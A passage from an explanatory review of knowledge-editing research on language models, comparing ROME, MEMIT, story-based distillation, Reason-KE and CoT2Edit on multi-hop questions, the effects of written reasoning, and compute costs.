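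Hase and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their model's residual stream has 512 dimensions, and correcting its mistakes raised accuracy on facts about other subjects by 2 points. The editing methods differed, so width may not be the only reason other facts were unharmed. A two-layer model also can't show much about facts that a larger model spreads over many layers.

Nishi and colleagues looked for the same effect in three pretrained models. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the months of the year form a ring in the middle layers. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of", moving the answer one, two or three months earlier. As this distance grew, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning benchmark gradually fell. The ring in Mamba 2.8B, which isn't a transformer, behaved similarly,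 but that model couldn't be tested on the benchmark. The edits were made in series, with three for each month, so conflicts between edits with the same subject may have added to the damage.

Single edits to GPT-2 XL gave a much weaker result. The researchers edited the model to place each of 25 European cities in another country, choosing either the nearest or the farthest of four alternatives in the model's representation. Choosing the farthest country produced only about 15 percent more distortion on average than choosing the nearest, whereas in the synthetic model one extra step on the ring had multiplied ROME's distortion by twelve. The researchers also couldn't find the expected tree of countries and cities in the model's vectors, and they didn't report whether the extra distortion made the model's answers worse.

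*ManiEdit* (2026), a method for inserting longer passages of text, builds on this idea by treating an edit as moving a small part of the representation while preserving the shape of the rest. Preserving that shape may prevent damage, but it wouldn't by itself make the model answer "France" when asked for the Space Needle's country.

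## Edited models in ordinary chat use

Most of the tests so far had edited models complete a sentence or give a short answer straight away. In ordinary chat use, a reply can be any length, so the model can work towards its answer in writing. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT edits under these conditions. Their results are the strongest evidence against the view that edits do not propagate.

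Researchers made one false edit at a time in four chat models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. They asked the edited models the multi-hop questions from EVOKE, the overfitting benchmark, such as which food the home city of Spike Hughes is famous for. They sent each question as an ordinary user message in the model's default chat format, without asking for step-by-step reasoning.

Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded each reply from 0 to 5 for factuality and fluency. A reply scored 5 for factuality if it clearly used the new fact and its conclusion followed from it, 3 if it mixed the new fact with the old one or barely carried out the second step, and 0 if it answered from the old fact. The table shows average factuality scores, rescaled to 0–100.

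| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | MEND | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 25.2 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 9.6 | 17.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 64.6 | 57.6 | 21.6 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 65.8 | 60.8 | 43.0 | 49.6 |

The unedited models scored in single figures, so the high scores must come from the edits. The judge also seems reliable. When human raters graded 100 replies with the same rubric, their average factuality score was 3.17 out of 5, against the judge's 3.21, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88. Fluency fell after ROME edits, from 98.4 to 90.2 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 97.4 to 77.4 in Llama-3.1-8B.

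In one example, a MEMIT edit changed the location of Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland. When asked about the official languages of the station's country, Qwen3.5-9B placed the station in Switzerland and listed German, French, Italian and Romansh. It also invented a location in the canton of Aargau. Another published example is less convincing because the right answer is the same with or without the edit. The edit changes an official language from English to German, and the model is asked which language family the official language belongs to, but both languages are West Germanic.

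### What a score of 65.8 means

The factuality score of 65.8 for ROME in Qwen3.5-9B is the average mark, 3.29 out of 5, converted to a scale of 100. Full marks went to 56.7 percent of replies and zero to 24.2 percent, so the other 19.1 percent must have averaged about 2.4 points. If only full marks count as success, the success rate is 56.7 percent, not 65.8 percent. Ye and colleagues give this breakdown only for ROME in Qwen3.5-9B, so the success rates behind the other averages are unknown.

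They describe the pattern as all-or-nothing, meaning that the model either recalls the new fact and completes the whole chain or doesn't use it at all. The rubric probably makes this pattern look a little stronger than it is, because a two-step question with one edited fact leaves few ways to be partly right. Either way, users see about one reply in four fail completely, usually because the model answers from the old fact or rejects the new one.

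### Why writing down the intermediate fact helps

Ye and colleagues had a language model sort the correct replies by how they reached the answer. Of the correct replies from the ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B, 81.3 percent stated the first fact and then the second, compared with 75 percent from the unedited model, so the edit hardly changed how it reasoned. Most of the remaining replies gave the final answer first, sometimes followed by an explanation.

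To answer without writing anything first, a model has to find both facts in one forward pass, a single run through its layers, and it must find the first early enough for later layers to look up the second. Writing "Switzerland" first removes this constraint, because the word becomes part of the text and the next forward pass processes it from the first layer. The model then only has to recall Switzerland's official languages, a fact the edit didn't change.

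The edit now only has to make the model write "Switzerland" after a mention of the station, which is what the search for a value optimises for. After that, the new fact is in the text, as it would be with in-context editing. This also explains the all-or-nothing pattern, because a model that writes "Germany" at the first step then reasons correctly from the old fact.

Writing in steps may even make subject overfitting less harmful. A model that produces "Switzerland" too readily gives a wrong answer if it has to name the languages immediately, but "Switzerland" is the right first step if the model can write a few sentences before answering.

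This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Ye and colleagues sorted only the correct replies, and the wrong ones may have contained step-by-step reasoning just as often. They also didn't repeat the questions with written reasoning forbidden and the same judge grading the replies. Their standard test can't replace that comparison, because it checks only whether the right answer is more probable than the edited object, and a third answer could be more probable than either. The older MQuAKE results support the account, since step-by-step prompting more than doubled ROME's score in GPT-J.

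### How far the chat result extends

All four models are small by the standards of 2026. Scores rose from the first model in the table to the last. Ye and colleagues attribute the rise to a growing ability to combine facts, which they link to recent reinforcement learning, but four models are too few to establish this explanation. Qwen1.5-0.5B, a tiny model from 2024, scored 49.6 with ROME, and Mistral-7B scored almost as high as the much newer Qwen3.5-9B. Their ranking also puts Mistral-7B above Llama-3.1-8B, which generally does better on standard benchmarks.

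The questions also favour ROME and MEMIT because they name the edited subject. A harder test would be a question where the edited subject is only an intermediate answer, such as the one about the capital of Picasso's country. Writing in steps should help there too, because it brings the subject's name into the text, but this experiment doesn't show whether it does.

Overfitting also persisted. By the usual comparison of probabilities, the same ROME-edited models still preferred the edited object on more than half of the questions about another property of the subject. When the new fact appeared in the prompt before a question about someone else, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the edited object 30.9 percent of the time before editing, 45.2 percent after ROME edits and 72.3 percent after MEMIT edits. The chat test contained neither kind of question, so it doesn't show whether an edited model would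 answer "Philadelphia" when a user asks about Spike Hughes's profession.

### When reasoning undoes an edit

In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite result for a larger model. They edited Qwen3-32B, which can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and tested it with and without that reasoning.

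They used two sets of edits. One has 341 false facts from MQuAKE. The other, FictBio, has 38 realistic updates, such as a new prime minister or company headquarters. Any new office-holder in FictBio is invented. They kept only multi-hop questions that the unedited model could answer from the old facts, so weak reasoning in the original model can't explain the failures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

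| Edits | Method | Edited fact, no reasoning | Edited fact, with reasoning | Multi-hop, no reasoning | Multi-hop, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE | ROME | 78.0 | 24.7 | 11.7 | 7.4 |
| MQuAKE | MEMIT | 93.2 | 28.9 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| FictBio | ROME | 90.3 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| FictBio | MEMIT | 91.2 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

When the model wrote out its reasoning, it usually failed to recall the edited fact even when asked about it directly, so it could rarely combine that fact with others. In one example, AlphaEdit had edited the model to name a fictional Marek Lepp as Estonia's head of state. When asked about the head of state of Toomas Hendrik Ilves's country, the model correctly worked out that the country was Estonia, but then gave the pre-edit answer, Alar Karis, even though its reasoning had already mentioned the edited subject.

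Unlike in the chat experiment, each of these models had received all the edits in its set. But accumulated damage can't be the main cause, because the same ROME-edited model recalled 90.3 percent of the FictBio facts when it answered immediately.

The length of the reasoning may matter more. The chat replies that Ye and colleagues print are a few sentences long, and most go straight from the new fact to its consequence. In a long chain of reasoning, a model has more chances to bring up the old fact, and the extra text can also shift the subject's key. Llama-3.1-70B, which reasons much more briefly than Qwen3-32B, lost less. Its recall of ROME-edited MQuAKE facts fell from 88.4 to 48.3 percent when it reasoned. A clearer test would be to make single edits in one model and vary only how long it reasons before answering.

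### Teaching a fact through a background story

Gao and colleagues propose training the model to use a new fact while it reasons. Their method has four steps:

1. Gemini 3 writes a short news story about the change. For example, one story reports that Eleanor Sterling has become prime minister of the United Kingdom.
2. The model to be edited writes questions that depend on the fact, such as who leads the country where Stonehenge stands.
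3. A copy of the model, the teacher, answers these questions with the story in its prompt.
4. Another copy, the student, usually sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's output probabilities.

The student can learn from the teacher's final answers alone or from its written reasoning as well. Qwen3-32B, when allowed to reason at test time, scored 43.6 percent on multi-hop questions about the false MQuAKE facts after training on answers alone, and 83.0 percent with the reasoning included. For the realistic FictBio updates, training on answers alone worked better, with 94.4 percent against 89.8 percent.

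A control experiment suggests that the practice questions, which cover consequences of the edit, explain only part of these gains. When Gao and colleagues kept the stories but trained the student only on direct questions about each new fact, it still scored 92.0 percent on FictBio's multi-hop questions. On the MQuAKE facts, the best score with direct questions was 60.8 percent, so practice with consequences added about 22 points there. This supports Ye and colleagues' main idea that a model that can recall a plausible new fact while reasoning can often work out the consequences for itself.

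The stories matter because they lead the model to treat the fact as true. When the researchers replaced them with bare statements and trained on written reasoning, the MQuAKE multi-hop score fell from 83.0 to 4.0 percent, and direct recall of the new facts fell from 97.9 to 2.2 percent. The teacher model had treated the bare statements as doubtful, writing of one supplied fact in its reasoning that "even if it's conflicting with real-world knowledge, I have to go with it". The student apparently learned to treat such facts as true only for the question at hand.

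Implausible facts cause a similar problem even with stories. The model trained only on answers got 89.0 percent of the MQuAKE questions right when it answered immediately, more than twice its score with reasoning. In one case it generated the new fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, labelled it fictional and reverted to what it had learned before. Some of the zeros in Ye and colleagues' experiment may have the same cause, since all of EVOKE's edits are false. But plausibility alone isn't enough to make ROME's edits work, since ROME did even worse on the realistic updates than on the false ones.

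Two other methods from 2026 aim to make new facts usable in reasoning. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives a two-hop example in which most rival methods failed at the first step, recalling the first new fact. Ordinary fine-tuning recalled that fact but failed to combine it with the second.

The other method, from *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026), edits a different kind of memory, in models that look up a stored vector for each short sequence of words. It searches for one change that produces the new answer across several wordings of the fact, then writes that change into the stored vectors. On MQuAKE with step-by-step prompting, the paper reports nearly three times the accuracy of the best competing method. A direct edit can therefore remain useful when a model reasons. However, this method only works on models with this kind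 of memory, and the paper's main comparison on CounterFact and zsRE leaves out ROME and MEMIT.

### Training a model to reason over supplied facts

A model can also learn the general skill of using new facts while the facts stay outside its weights. In *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to read a list of updates, pick out the relevant ones, apply them and then reason to an answer. Their method, Reason-KE, averaged 90.2 percent on 3,000 MQuAKE questions, compared with 8.8 percent for ROME.

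The two methods had different tasks, because Reason-KE had the new facts in its prompt and ROME had to recall them from the weights. In 1,852 of the 3,000 cases, one of the supplied facts contained the final answer. The published scores imply that Reason-KE got about 89 percent of the other 1,148 right when the prompt held only relevant facts, and about 73 percent when it also held the largest number of irrelevant ones.

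Wu and colleagues' test questions may also have been in their training data. They state that the two sets don't overlap, but they trained on 9,218 items, the size of the full MQuAKE set of false facts. Zhong and colleagues had taken their 3,000 test questions from that set, and Wu and colleagues may have tested on the same 3,000.

Written reasoning seems to help the model mainly with selecting the right facts. When trained to give only answers, the model still scored 92.0 percent if every supplied fact was relevant. In the test with the most irrelevant facts, it scored 38.4 percent, while the version that reasoned in writing scored 87.5 percent.

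Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, combine similar training with reinforcement learning and a search system that finds the relevant update for each question. Their method, CoT2Edit, scored 92.0 percent on their MQuAKE measure of multi-hop ability in Llama-3-8B, compared with 60.4 for ROME and 64.0 for MEMIT. ROME's score is far above the 8.8 percent that Wu and colleagues report and the 11.7 percent that Gao and colleagues found in Qwen3-32B without reasoning, so this measure is probably much more lenient. The gap between methods in this study is therefore more informative than the scores.

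### What the alternatives cost

Fu and colleagues timed ten edits in Llama-3-8B. ROME took about 211 seconds and MEMIT 183, or roughly 20 seconds per fact. The figures for the other methods come from different models and hardware, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Method | Training before any edits | Cost of each new fact | Extra work for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama-3-8B | None | About 21 seconds | None |
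| Background stories, Qwen3-32B | None | 0.26 GPU-hours on MQuAKE, 0.6 on FictBio | None |
| Reason-KE, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 to 120 minutes on four A100 graphics cards | Almost none | Finding and reading the facts, then reasoning |
| CoT2Edit | Up to 4 hours | Almost none | Finding and reading the facts, then reasoning |

The story method takes a quarter of a GPU-hour per fact, more than 40 times as long as a ROME edit, though the model is four times as large. It also needs someone or something to write the stories, unless a news report of the change already exists. Gao and colleagues found that half the training questions gave similar results, so training could probably take less time.

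Reason-KE and CoT2Edit use less compute than ROME once there are enough updates to offset the initial training. CoT2Edit took 1.93 seconds to answer, compared with 1.55 for a ROME-edited model. But both methods depend on finding the right fact for every question, and the model goes back to its old answer whenever the search fails. A model trained on stories carries the new fact in its weights, which ROME and MEMIT were meant to achieve with much less compute.
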